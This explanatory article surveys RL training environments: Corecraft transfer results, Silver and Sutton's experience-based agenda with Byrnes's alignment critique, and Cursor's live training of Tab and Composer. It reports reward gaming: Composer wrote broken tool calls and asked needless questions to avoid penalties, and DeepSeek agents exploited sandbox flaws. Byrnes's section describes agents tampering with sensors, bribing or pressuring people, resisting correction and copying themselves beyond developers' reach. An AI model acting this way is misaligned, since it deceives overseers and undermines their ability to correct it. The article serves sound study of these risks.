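A developer that buys a simulated computer shop usually wants the training to improve its model at other work too. Mehta and colleagues at Surge tested how well the gains from one such shop, Corecraft, carry over to other tasks. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a single pass through 1,000 Corecraft tasks. The training used a version of the group-relative rule, with 16 attempts at each task. They then tested the model on 150 other Corecraft tasks and on three outside benchmarks.

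| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, 150 unseen tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-bench, customer service for another retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, 108 long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL, several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL, single tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |

After training in Corecraft, GLM 4.6 scored level with GPT-5.1 and above Claude Opus 4.5 on Corecraft's tasks, though neither of those models had trained there. Toolathlon is the most informative of the outside tests because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with customer support. GLM 4.6 also became more reliable on Toolathlon. It solved 19 of the 108 tasks on all three runs, up from 10, while the number it solved at least once rose only from 32 to 38.

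At the prices Barber and Denain report, 1,000 tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. That is a modest price for improving a model at several kinds of work, if the environment caused the improvement. But the experiment only compares a model before and after training. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a second copy for the same length of time on cheaper or less realistic tasks, so any reasonable practice with tools might have produced some of the same gains. They suggest that realistic workflows, varied tasks and expert rubrics explain the transfer, but leave the comparisons that could establish this to future work.

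Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells environments to Z.ai, and that these environments contributed a good deal to GLM 4.6, the starting model. If so, the model had already been trained in Surge's environments, and the experiment measures the effect of adding one more.

Corecraft's reward also depends less on the state of the shop than its design would suggest. The agent can process a return, which changes the database, but the reward is based on the agent's final response. A language model checks that response against the rubric, and the reward is the share of criteria met, so 8 out of 10 earns 0.8. A typical criterion is that the response should point out that a power supply is too weak for a customer's graphics card. Corecraft therefore combines a checked-answer reward with a stateful sandbox. Plato, by contrast, says it checks both the end result and whether the agent followed the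 rules along the way.

### Whether hand-building can keep up

Mechanize believes developers will move toward expensive, carefully made tasks. It argues that computing and data complement each other, so a developer that spends heavily on one but little on the other wastes most of its money. In August 2025, it predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. They would rely less on automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors, and more on full-time experts who spend months on a project. Later tasks might have an agent run a mock online business or repair a large computer system under heavy load. Several months after the prediction, when Barber and Denain did their interviews, the usual price was still no more than $2,000.

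Published work from China makes the case for building every software task by hand look weaker than it did in 2025. Chen and colleagues produced 807,693 coding tasks with an automated pipeline; at $1,000 each, that many would cost about $808 million. DeepSeek credited the gains in its September 2026 model to better and more varied tasks, as Mechanize would expect, but agents wrote and checked many of them. Expert labour may still be necessary for work that has no public record, such as private-equity deals.

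Tasks also become too easy as models improve. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Wu estimates that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to double every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models, which is an 8- to 16-fold increase over two years. If costs rose in proportion, a $1,000 task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 by then, although better models should also make tasks cheaper to build. Interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to growth. Finding experts was manageable, but it was hard to supervise them and make sure they didn't use a language model to do the work.

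Another doubt is that a model learns little from each attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model can learn from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may need thousands or millions of tokens to get one result. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information. If the model passes 2% of the time, the average is about 0.14 bits, because failure is nearly certain in advance. On Mechanize's figures, 64 attempts at such a task would use 32 million tokens and yield about 9 bits. Rubrics with many criteria yield more information, which is one reason to pay experts to write them.

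Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, comparing the method to sucking supervision through a straw. He had said in August that environments were promising but reward functions were suspect, so he objected more to how models learn in environments than to the environments themselves. He gave the method considerable credit in his review of 2025, which Barber and Denain quote, writing that models trained on checkable tasks in many environments "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning'".

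Dwarkesh Patel's own objection, in a December 2025 essay, was that people don't need to practice with every piece of software they might one day use. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, Patel argued, teaching them Excel and web browsing in advance is largely pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is further away than the developers claim. The first claim is too strong. A model that learns on the job still has to be useful enough on its first day for someone to employ it, and the Corecraft results suggest that practice in one setting can help in others, so a developer may need far fewer environments than there are jobs. In November 2026, Patel announced a new view of the pace of progress and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was AI's rapid advance in mathematics, where tasks need little or no environment, so the new forecast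 isn't an endorsement of hand-built workplaces.

Some people argue that developers have so far spent their computing power on poor environments, and that performance will jump once they obtain good ones. The online essay *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* disputes this. The market's steady growth gives the sceptics some support. Suppliers have been improving their products all along, so better environments may already be part of the existing trend in performance and needn't cause a jump.

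The share of progress that depends on environments has changed over time. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives figures for how well its newer pretrained models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR calculated from these figures that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Pretraining needs no simulated shops or offices, so environments are not the only source of progress. Stronger pretrained models also change which environments developers need to buy, because these models can learn from harder tasks that earlier models always failed.

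## The proposal that agents learn from streams of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that AI agents learn mainly from what happens after they act. A company that sells a simulated office, by contrast, decides in advance what an agent will practise and what counts as success. Silver led the research behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on reinforcement learning. They predict that agents that learn mainly from experience will gain superhuman abilities in many fields, and that the data from this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's models.

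They believe that developers have used most of the human-made data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and that progress from imitation alone is slowing. The claim about slowing looks weaker now that pretraining has sped up, by METR's calculation. But no amount of human data contains a proof that nobody has found. To make discoveries like that, they argue, an agent needs data that improves as the agent does, which it can produce by acting and observing the results.

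### From episodes to streams

Developers usually train agents in separate episodes and reset the environment after each. Silver and Sutton want an agent to have a single stream of actions and observations that continues for months or years, as a person does. Their examples include a health assistant that tracks a user's sleep, exercise and diet through a wearable device, and a tutor that adjusts its teaching as a student learns a language. In a stream, an agent can accept a short-term setback for a benefit that comes much later.

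Without a final score, the agent needs another way to tell which steps helped. Silver and Sutton want to revive and improve older methods, including temporal difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988. The agent keeps predicting its future reward and learns from changes in the prediction:

error = reward received now + *γ* × new prediction − old prediction

The number *γ*, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. For example, a tutor might expect a student to score 60 in a Spanish exam six months away, then expect 64 after two weeks of conversation practice. With *γ* at 1 and no reward yet, the error is 0 + 64 − 60 = +4. The tutor raises its earlier prediction and becomes more likely to choose conversation practice. Tencent's critic for T1 also predicted a final reward, but Tencent trained it by comparing each prediction with the score at the end of the attempt.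 Learning from later predictions avoids waiting for the final score, but those predictions may be wrong. If the tutor overestimates the benefit of conversation practice, it may keep recommending it until the exam result arrives.

Silver and Sutton also want agents to do more than converse. They welcomed the first models that could operate a computer through its screen, and they expect later agents to point telescopes or control robotic arms in laboratories.

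Finally, they doubt that human language is the best medium for reasoning. A model that learns to match human answers can inherit human errors. If it had learned from the experts of 300 years ago, it might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and anyone grading it with an answer key from that time would have marked a better theory wrong. They suggest that an agent learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. The health assistant could predict how recommending a gym or a health podcast would change a user's heart rate and sleep. It could then choose one and use the real readings to correct the model.

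### Judging a recipe or tasting the cake

The proposal centers on rewards. Before 2024, much of the training after pretraining relied on people, or models of their preferences, to judge answers without seeing what came of them. This is like an expert judging a cake recipe by reading it rather than tasting the cake. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and argue that it limits how good an agent can become.

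Suppose an agent proposes two cake recipes. The expert gives the familiar one 8 out of 10 and the strange one 5, but people who eat the cakes give them 6 and 9. If the expert's scores are the reward, training moves the agent away from the better cake, and more training makes this worse. An agent trained on prejudgement can still make discoveries, but only ones the expert can recognise as good in advance. These may go well beyond what the expert could invent. For example, an expert who has never thought of adding olive oil might still see from the recipe that it would work.

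Their alternative is the grounded reward, a signal that arises from the environment itself. Silver and Sutton list dozens of candidates, including profit, exam results, energy consumption and "likes". A person can provide one too, by reporting a consequence such as the taste of a cake or the pain of a headache. The category overlaps with live-outcome rewards but isn't identical, because Silver and Sutton also accept measurements from a simulator:

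| Reward | Grounded? | Live outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| An expert scores a cake recipe before anyone bakes it | No | No |
| Someone who ate the cake reports how it tasted | Yes | Yes |
| A simulator calculates the strength of a new material | Yes | No |
| Instruments measure carbon dioxide in the air | Yes | Yes |

Grounded rewards from people take more work to collect than prejudgements. An expert could score hundreds of recipes in a day, but each judgement of taste requires baking a cake and having someone eat it. People's tastes also differ, so the agent would need ratings from several people to learn whether one recipe is better than another. This is a large practical obstacle for an agent that learns through millions of attempts.

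### A reward that the user can adjust

Silver and Sutton sketch a reward function that adapts to the user, because maximising one signal, such as profit, wouldn't make an agent do what a particular user wants. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and combines the relevant signals into one number. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who asks to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

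The scheme has two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise the combined signal. At the upper level, the user's feedback changes how the function combines the signals. In a simple version for fitness, the lower level would maximise

reward = *a* × fall in resting heart rate + *b* × extra hours of sleep + *c* × extra thousands of steps

and the upper level would look for values of *a*, *b* and *c* that lead to behaviour the user likes. A wearable device can supply readings all day, while the user might give feedback once a week, so a little human data could guide a great deal of learning.

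Suppose the function starts with *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, and the assistant can choose among three plans. The user tries the plan with the highest reward and complains of exhaustion, so the upper level raises *b* to 4 and cuts *c* to 0.3.

| Plan | Heart rate, beats per minute | Sleep per night | Steps per day | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exercise | 3 lower | +0.5 hours | +3,000 | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 | 3 + 2 + 0.9 = 5.9 |
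| Long walks late at night | 2 lower | −1 hour | +10,000 | 2 − 2 + 10 = 10 | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 |
| A sleeping pill every night | No change | +2 hours | No change | 4 | 8 |

The feedback stops the night walks, as Silver and Sutton intend, but it also makes the sleeping pill the best plan, ahead of moderate exercise. The user may feel rested and give good feedback for months, so neither level would detect a problem until the user became dependent on the pills. Feedback can correct only what the user notices and dislikes. The assistant could add a signal for medication, but only after someone had anticipated this failure or suffered it.

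The fitness assistant is the opposite of a coding agent on most of the five questions. Its actions affect a real person, so it cannot go back to the same starting point and try another programme. A change in resting heart rate may take weeks to appear. The reward depends on what the assistant did, but also on whether the user caught flu or started a stressful job.

### Evidence from closed problems

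Silver and Sutton's main evidence that the transition had begun was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They also cited DeepSeek-R1.

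AlphaProof supports Silver and Sutton's claim that an agent can go beyond its human examples, because the proof checker accepts any valid proof, including one no person would have thought of. DeepSeek-R1 supports the claim less well, because its mathematics reward depended on matching a reference answer. Silver and Sutton warn that a model trained to match expert answers may inherit the experts' mistakes.

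Both systems learned on closed problems with exact checks. A program could grade an attempt in moments, the model could try again from the same point, and nothing outside the problem affected the score. A fitness assistant has none of these advantages. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this gap, writing that earlier agents mastered games but didn't move from simulations to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. They expect general-purpose agents and more flexible rewards to make that move possible. However, their two main examples show how far reinforcement learning can go with exact rewards, and provide little evidence of how well it works without them.

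### Why they think experience could make AI safer

Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals by itself gives people fewer opportunities to step in, so it has to be more trustworthy. If it stops reasoning in human terms, people will find it harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton also mention misuse and job losses, and call for more safety research.

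They weigh three possible benefits against these risks. The first is that an agent that keeps learning can adapt to changes such as a hardware failure or a pandemic. It could also adjust its behaviour if it notices that it is upsetting people. A model with fixed weights might repeat the same mistake until its developer releases a new version.

Silver and Sutton also argue that people can correct a bad reward. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make paperclips turns all the Earth's resources into paperclips. Under the two-level scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when someone exploits a loophole, and add that neither process guarantees perfect alignment.

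The third benefit is that waiting for physical results could slow an AI's efforts to improve itself. Drug trials in people, for example, take time however clever the drug's designer is. The delay applies only to progress that depends on such results. An agent that writes better training software can test much of it on a computer.

### Byrnes's reply

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning agents, but argues that the two-level scheme would produce agents with no concern for people. They would cooperate with people only when it served their goals, and would otherwise turn on them. Byrnes works full-time on aligning agents of this kind.

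Much of the reply describes ways an agent could earn the reward without helping the user. The fitness assistant could take the tracker off the user's wrist and attach it to a paint shaker. If this added 30,000 steps a day, the assistant would earn 9 points even under the revised formula above, more than from any of the three plans. A more powerful assistant could force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years could accumulate money in case it proved useful, or bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into saying they are satisfied.

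Byrnes argues that the upper level doesn't solve this, because it only chooses among reward functions. If an agent could exploit every available combination of heart rate, profit and other signals, choosing better among them wouldn't help. Silver and Sutton could answer that a combination needn't be safe forever, as long as people can replace it when something goes wrong. Developers already work like this. DeepSeek, for example, tightened its sandboxes after finding that agents had exploited security flaws in them.

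Byrnes expects that approach to work for quite a while and then fail suddenly, once agents plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. In the fitness example, if the user complains and gets the formula changed, the agent will switch from the night walks to the sleeping pill. The original formula scores the walks at 10 and the pill at 4, so an agent that judges its future by that formula would lose 6 points and has a reason to discourage the complaint. An agent that instead cares about whatever reward it will actually receive has a reason to steer the user towards a formula that is easy to satisfy. Today's fitness apps couldn't do much to act on either motive, but a very capable agent might hide what it was doing or copy itself somewhere its developers couldn't reach.

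Even with a perfect reward function, an agent that plans ahead relies on learned predictions of reward, which can be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. The real reward corrects the prediction only afterwards, which is too late if the plan was to escape or rewrite the reward function. People's predictions can also override their rewards. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they expect to regret taking it, even though it would feel good. That choice is sensible for a person, but if an agent made similar choices, a developer relying on the reward to control it would find it hard to predict the results.

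One remedy Byrnes considers is a reward that covers only the next hour. This would give the agent less reason to gather power, much as the sealed room does for the agent of Cohen and colleagues, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Another is to describe the goal more carefully, which Byrnes argues is difficult because developers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language, a point repeated in *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025). This objection is weaker now that many developers use language models to grade attempts against written instructions. Such graders can correctly reject a shaken tracker as evidence of exercise. They also make mistakes that an agent can learn to exploit. ByteDance's model, for example, accepted failed attempts as successes. Byrnes expects learned graders to change the form of the problem without removing it.

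Sutton replied to Byrnes on X the next day. In an earlier talk that Byrnes discusses, Sutton had questioned why people already fear AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes points out that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is itself an attempt to reason about such systems. Silver had been more cautious on a DeepMind podcast, where he said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. He thought, though, that feedback about human distress could make them safer than existing ones.

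Another answer, from a reader of Byrnes's post, is that reward hacking also makes an agent less useful, so developers may have to solve it before they can build extremely capable systems. In that case, developers would gain the tools for alignment along with the capabilities. Byrnes accepts part of this for reasoning models like OpenAI's o3, because developers can often see when these models lie or cheat and penalise them for it. He disagrees about agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning and can anticipate the penalty.

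Byrnes identifies a gap in the proposal, which depends on people being able to correct the agent but doesn't explain why a capable agent would let them. His argument doesn't show that every such design would probably lead to disaster. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but says that nobody, including him, has a good plan for one.

### Ineffable Intelligence and built worlds

Silver left Google DeepMind around the end of 2025 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 the company raised the largest seed round in European history, $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned to beat leading players of the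 video game StarCraft II.

Ineffable wants to build what Silver calls a superlearner, which would discover all knowledge, from basic movement to new science, through its own experience. Investor Sequoia Capital's announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describes an agent that learns without pretraining or imitation, "in a world built to teach it". That world is presumably a simulation or a collection of simulations. Another investor's page, Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence*, also describes a system that learns by interacting with environments.

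In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton expected agents to build on existing AI, but Ineffable intends to start without human data. Its plan also departs from the paper's emphasis on real-world experience, although the paper left room for simulators. The precedent is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone and found strategies that changed how people play. But nobody has rules that describe a hospital or an economy as completely as the rules of Go describe the game.

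Simulation still has strong practical advantages. An agent that received one real-world result a day would need more than 14,000 years to match R1-Zero's 5.3 million graded attempts, whereas a simulator can run thousands of attempts at once and reset them all.

### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*, both left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company, because they wanted to rethink deep learning completely. Their argument against relying on simulation is the big world hypothesis, which Javed presented at the University of Alberta in 2023. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises it as the claim that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent.

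Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters. Even if the agent used all of them to model people, it would have only about 120 for each person alive and none for the weather, the internet or anything else. It therefore has to work with rough approximations, and one that is good today may be poor next month. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, the founders apply the same reasoning to simulators, which are also far simpler than the world. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" and conclude that an agent has to keep updating its approximations from real experience.

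Continual learning can help even in a world with fixed rules. Suppose that 90% of a café's customers order coffee in the morning and 90% order tea in the afternoon, with equal numbers in each half of the day. An agent that is too simple to track the time must predict each order. If it learns one fixed answer, it is right half the time. If it keeps updating its prediction to match the last order, it is right about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A larger agent that knew the time could reach 90% without further learning. The hypothesis is that every agent in the real world is like the simple one, because it never has room for every important pattern.

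Making the agent bigger might not help. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes a setting in which an agent remains limited whatever its capacity, because the agent is part of the environment. This is a theoretical result about that setting, and it doesn't show how much a limited agent would lose by learning from a good simulator.

Oak Lab's approach has to overcome a shortage of real experience, a problem that simulators avoid. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants new algorithms that learn from each observation as it arrives, without storing or replaying data. The eventual goal is to run the trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

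Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says in the podcast that this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and colleagues developed before Oak Lab existed. The algorithm regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that the network can go on learning, but the network can still forget what it learned before.

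### How far apart the two companies are

Both founders want agents to build their own world models, which predict the results of their actions. They differ over where agents should get the experience that corrects those predictions. Ineffable's agents seem to get it from environments that people or programs have built. If an environment omits something important, an agent can't discover the omission from inside it. Oak Lab's agents are supposed to learn from the world, which includes everything relevant but supplies experience slowly and without resets. An agent could learn general skills in simulations and continue learning in use, but it would still face Oak Lab's problem of learning efficiently from a single stream.

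Their choices also affect the safety arguments in the 2025 paper. Simulated experience arrives as fast as the hardware can produce it, so Ineffable's approach gives up some of the delay that Silver and Sutton counted as a benefit. It also gives up pretraining on human text, which Byrnes considers the main reason that today's models behave decently. Oak Lab would keep the delay, but its agents would keep changing after release. A developer would then learn less from a pre-release safety test about how an agent would behave after a year of further experience.

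Neither company appears to have demonstrated its central idea yet. Ineffable had no product in June 2026, when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it confirmed its new hires and declined to comment further. Oak Lab was newer still and hoped to create its low-power agent one day (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). AlphaZero shows what Silver's methods can do in a world with complete rules, and continual backprop addresses one obstacle to learning indefinitely. Neither is an example of an agent that acquired broad abilities from a long stream of real experience.

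## Cursor's training on the reactions of its users

A product already in use can also supply the kind of experience Silver and Sutton want. Cursor, a company known for its AI code editor, has trained two language models on how programmers respond to the models' output. Tab suggests the next edit as someone types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. Composer is the best-documented case of a language-model agent learning from live outcomes, partly because Cursor has described two ways Composer learned to cheat. SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion in August 2026 (Engadget, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*) and renamed the product Grok Build on November 30 (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

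### Learning when to stay silent

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* in September 2025 that the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor a lot of data on which suggestions people accept.

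A wrong suggestion is distracting, and sometimes no model could know what the programmer intends. One solution is a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had one in 2022. It combined 11 facts, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score, and Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to stay silent, so it put the decision into the reward. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it has an expected reward of

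0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns +0.15 on average, so Tab does better to show it, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so Tab does better to show nothing. The same method works for any threshold *t*, with a reward of 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection. For a 15% threshold like Copilot's, the rewards would be +0.85 and −0.15.

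The model does not have to be given the value of *p*. Suppose Tab shows ten suggestions in similar situations and users accept one. The acceptance contributes +0.75 and the nine rejections −2.25, so the total of −1.5 makes similar suggestions less likely. If users accept four of the ten, the total is +1.5 and such suggestions become more common. Showing no suggestion gives a reward of zero, but it also gives no information about how the user would have responded to one. Tab therefore has to keep some randomness in its behaviour. Otherwise, training could never reveal that users would now accept a suggestion Tab had stopped making. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated, and also took account of the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code to suggest more.

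This calculation is valid only for on-policy data, so Cursor had to release each new version to users to see how they responded. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most developers at the time released a new model every few months.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected fewer. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 in the same period, and users would accept about 303 and reject 487, down from 700. Tab had become better at holding back bad suggestions, but this result doesn't show that it had become better at writing code.

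### A new version every five hours

Composer takes an instruction such as "add a password reset page", reads and edits files, runs commands and reports back. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended Tab's method to this agent. It argues that a simulated coding environment can reproduce the computer well but not the person using it. A developer could have another model play the user, but that model's mistakes would become part of the training. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment, and then behaves differently than in production.

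Each cycle of what Cursor calls real-time RL has five steps:

1. **Collect.** The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. One cycle uses billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. **Score.** Software turns the responses into rewards.
3. **Update.** The training system works out how to adjust all the model's weights.
4. **Test.** Cursor runs the new version on a set of benchmarks to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything. One of them, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the company's own engineering work.
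5. **Deploy.** If the results are good, the new version goes to users who have chosen Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day and keep the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, if the current version asks a question before editing in 10% of requests, and users would be happiest with 15%, training on their reactions would rightly raise the rate. But if training continued on the same reactions after the rate had reached 15%, it would keep raising it towards 20% or 30%, because those reactions came from when questions were too rare. Reactions to the new version would show that the rate was about right.

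Live training also can't compare several attempts at the same task, as the group-relative rule does, because each real request produces only one attempt. An angry reply may mean that the attempt was poor, or that nearly any attempt at that request would have failed. Cursor needs very large batches to average out these differences. Cassano also calls the method "pretty inefficient" because some of the hardware sits idle while Cursor waits for reactions to the latest version. Failures are more serious than in a simulation, because they waste a customer's time and not just computing time.

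### What the test on users found

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions of a product. Composer 1.5 already had a great deal of reinforcement learning behind it. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), this stage had been scaled up 20-fold from the first Composer, and the training after pretraining had used more computation than pretraining itself. Real-time RL brought these further changes:

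| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long the user waits) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates. If 80% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, about 82% persisted afterwards. That improvement is small but probably not due to chance, because it would be twice its standard error with about 3,800 independent edits in each group, and Cursor has far more than that.

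The improvement is hard to interpret, because an agent can raise the share of edits that persist by attempting fewer difficult ones. Suppose users keep 95% of an agent's 80 easy edits and half of its 20 risky ones, or 86 of 100. If the agent avoids ten of the risky edits, users keep 81 of 90, so the rate rises to 90% although they end up with less working code. The drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is some evidence against this explanation, because people whose requests go undone tend to complain. The number of kept edits per request would be better evidence, but Cursor hasn't published it.

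Cursor has also kept Composer's exact reward secret, and Cassano declined to describe it in the interview. It depends partly on the edits the model makes and partly on signs that users were happy or unhappy with the result. In April 2026, Cursor described two measures it uses to judge its agent. The Keep Rate is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's next messages, counting a move to another feature as a good sign and a pasted error report as a bad one. Cursor was using similar measures by November 2025, when it reported that better code search had led users to keep more code and make fewer dissatisfied requests. The reward therefore very likely depends in part on whether code stays in the codebase.

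### Two ways to avoid a bad score

The first loophole Composer found was in how Cursor handled invalid tool calls. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. A discarded example could not earn a negative reward, so Composer learned to write a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task.

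The arithmetic is the same as when Tab shows no suggestion. Suppose success scores +1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding. A real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call scores 0. Broken calls could become more common without any positive reward, because each failure that counted made the actions in it less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, the alternatives became more likely, including broken calls, which training never penalized. Cursor fixed this by keeping such examples and scoring them as failures.

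The second loophole was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Cursor wanted Composer to ask for clarification when an instruction was ambiguous, as a careful programmer would. But part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, and it began to put off risky edits by asking questions. Because of a quirk in the reward function, it was never penalised however many questions it asked, and without a correction the share of requests that led to an edit would have collapsed. Cursor saw the decline through its monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the rate settled. It hasn't said what it changed.

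Tab earns zero for making no suggestion, and Cursor chose the other two rewards to set the threshold at 25%. Composer could also earn zero in two other ways that Cursor had not accounted for. Developers can easily overlook these because each results from a reasonable decision about which data to use or which part of the work to score.

### Whether a kept edit is a correct one

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores reactions. They also argue that it is harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and won't tolerate it, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Each attempt therefore helps developers find a flaw in the training system.

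Their own examples only partly support this argument. Cursor noticed the needless questions from a chart of editing rates, while the reward function still didn't penalise them. The questions may well have annoyed users, but that annoyance didn't lower the score enough to stop the behaviour. Developers can also catch cheating in closed environments if they look at more than the score. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes adding a check on task quality and a monitor of the agent's behaviour to its training on software repairs. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

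Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. When the Composer results appeared, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, questioned that condition. The commenter argued that people accept some code because it is correct and some because fixing it would be more work than living with it, so training on acceptance favours code that is just good enough that people don't bother to fix it. The objection also applies to persistence, since code that nobody bothers to fix stays in the codebase.

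Users can't give feedback on faults they don't see. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but stores passwords without encrypting them. The user sees that it works, keeps the edit and sends a friendly follow-up message, so the attempt is a success by every signal Cursor has described. A test in a simulated environment could have caught the fault if its author had thought to check how passwords were stored. However, a user will notice if the page doesn't match the design of the rest of the site, which a test is likely to miss. Cursor therefore has good reason to use both kinds of reward.

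Another commenter wanted the signal to include what happened to the code later, such as whether reviewers rejected it, whether it was still running in production after two months, and how many incidents it caused. Those outcomes are much closer to correctness, but they would arrive too late for Cursor's method. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 288 versions in 60 days, so the reward would apply to a model it had long since replaced. Other people would also have changed the code by then, so an incident might be their fault.

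Users can also manipulate a reward that depends on their reactions. Commenters in the same discussion worried that a small group might repeatedly choose a malicious software package for some unusual task until Composer began recommending it to everyone. Large batches make this harder for common requests, but a rare task might have only a few dozen users in a cycle. Commenters also worried that companies' private code might enter the training data. Customers who refuse to share their data contribute no feedback, so the model learns mostly from people who don't mind sharing or haven't changed the setting.

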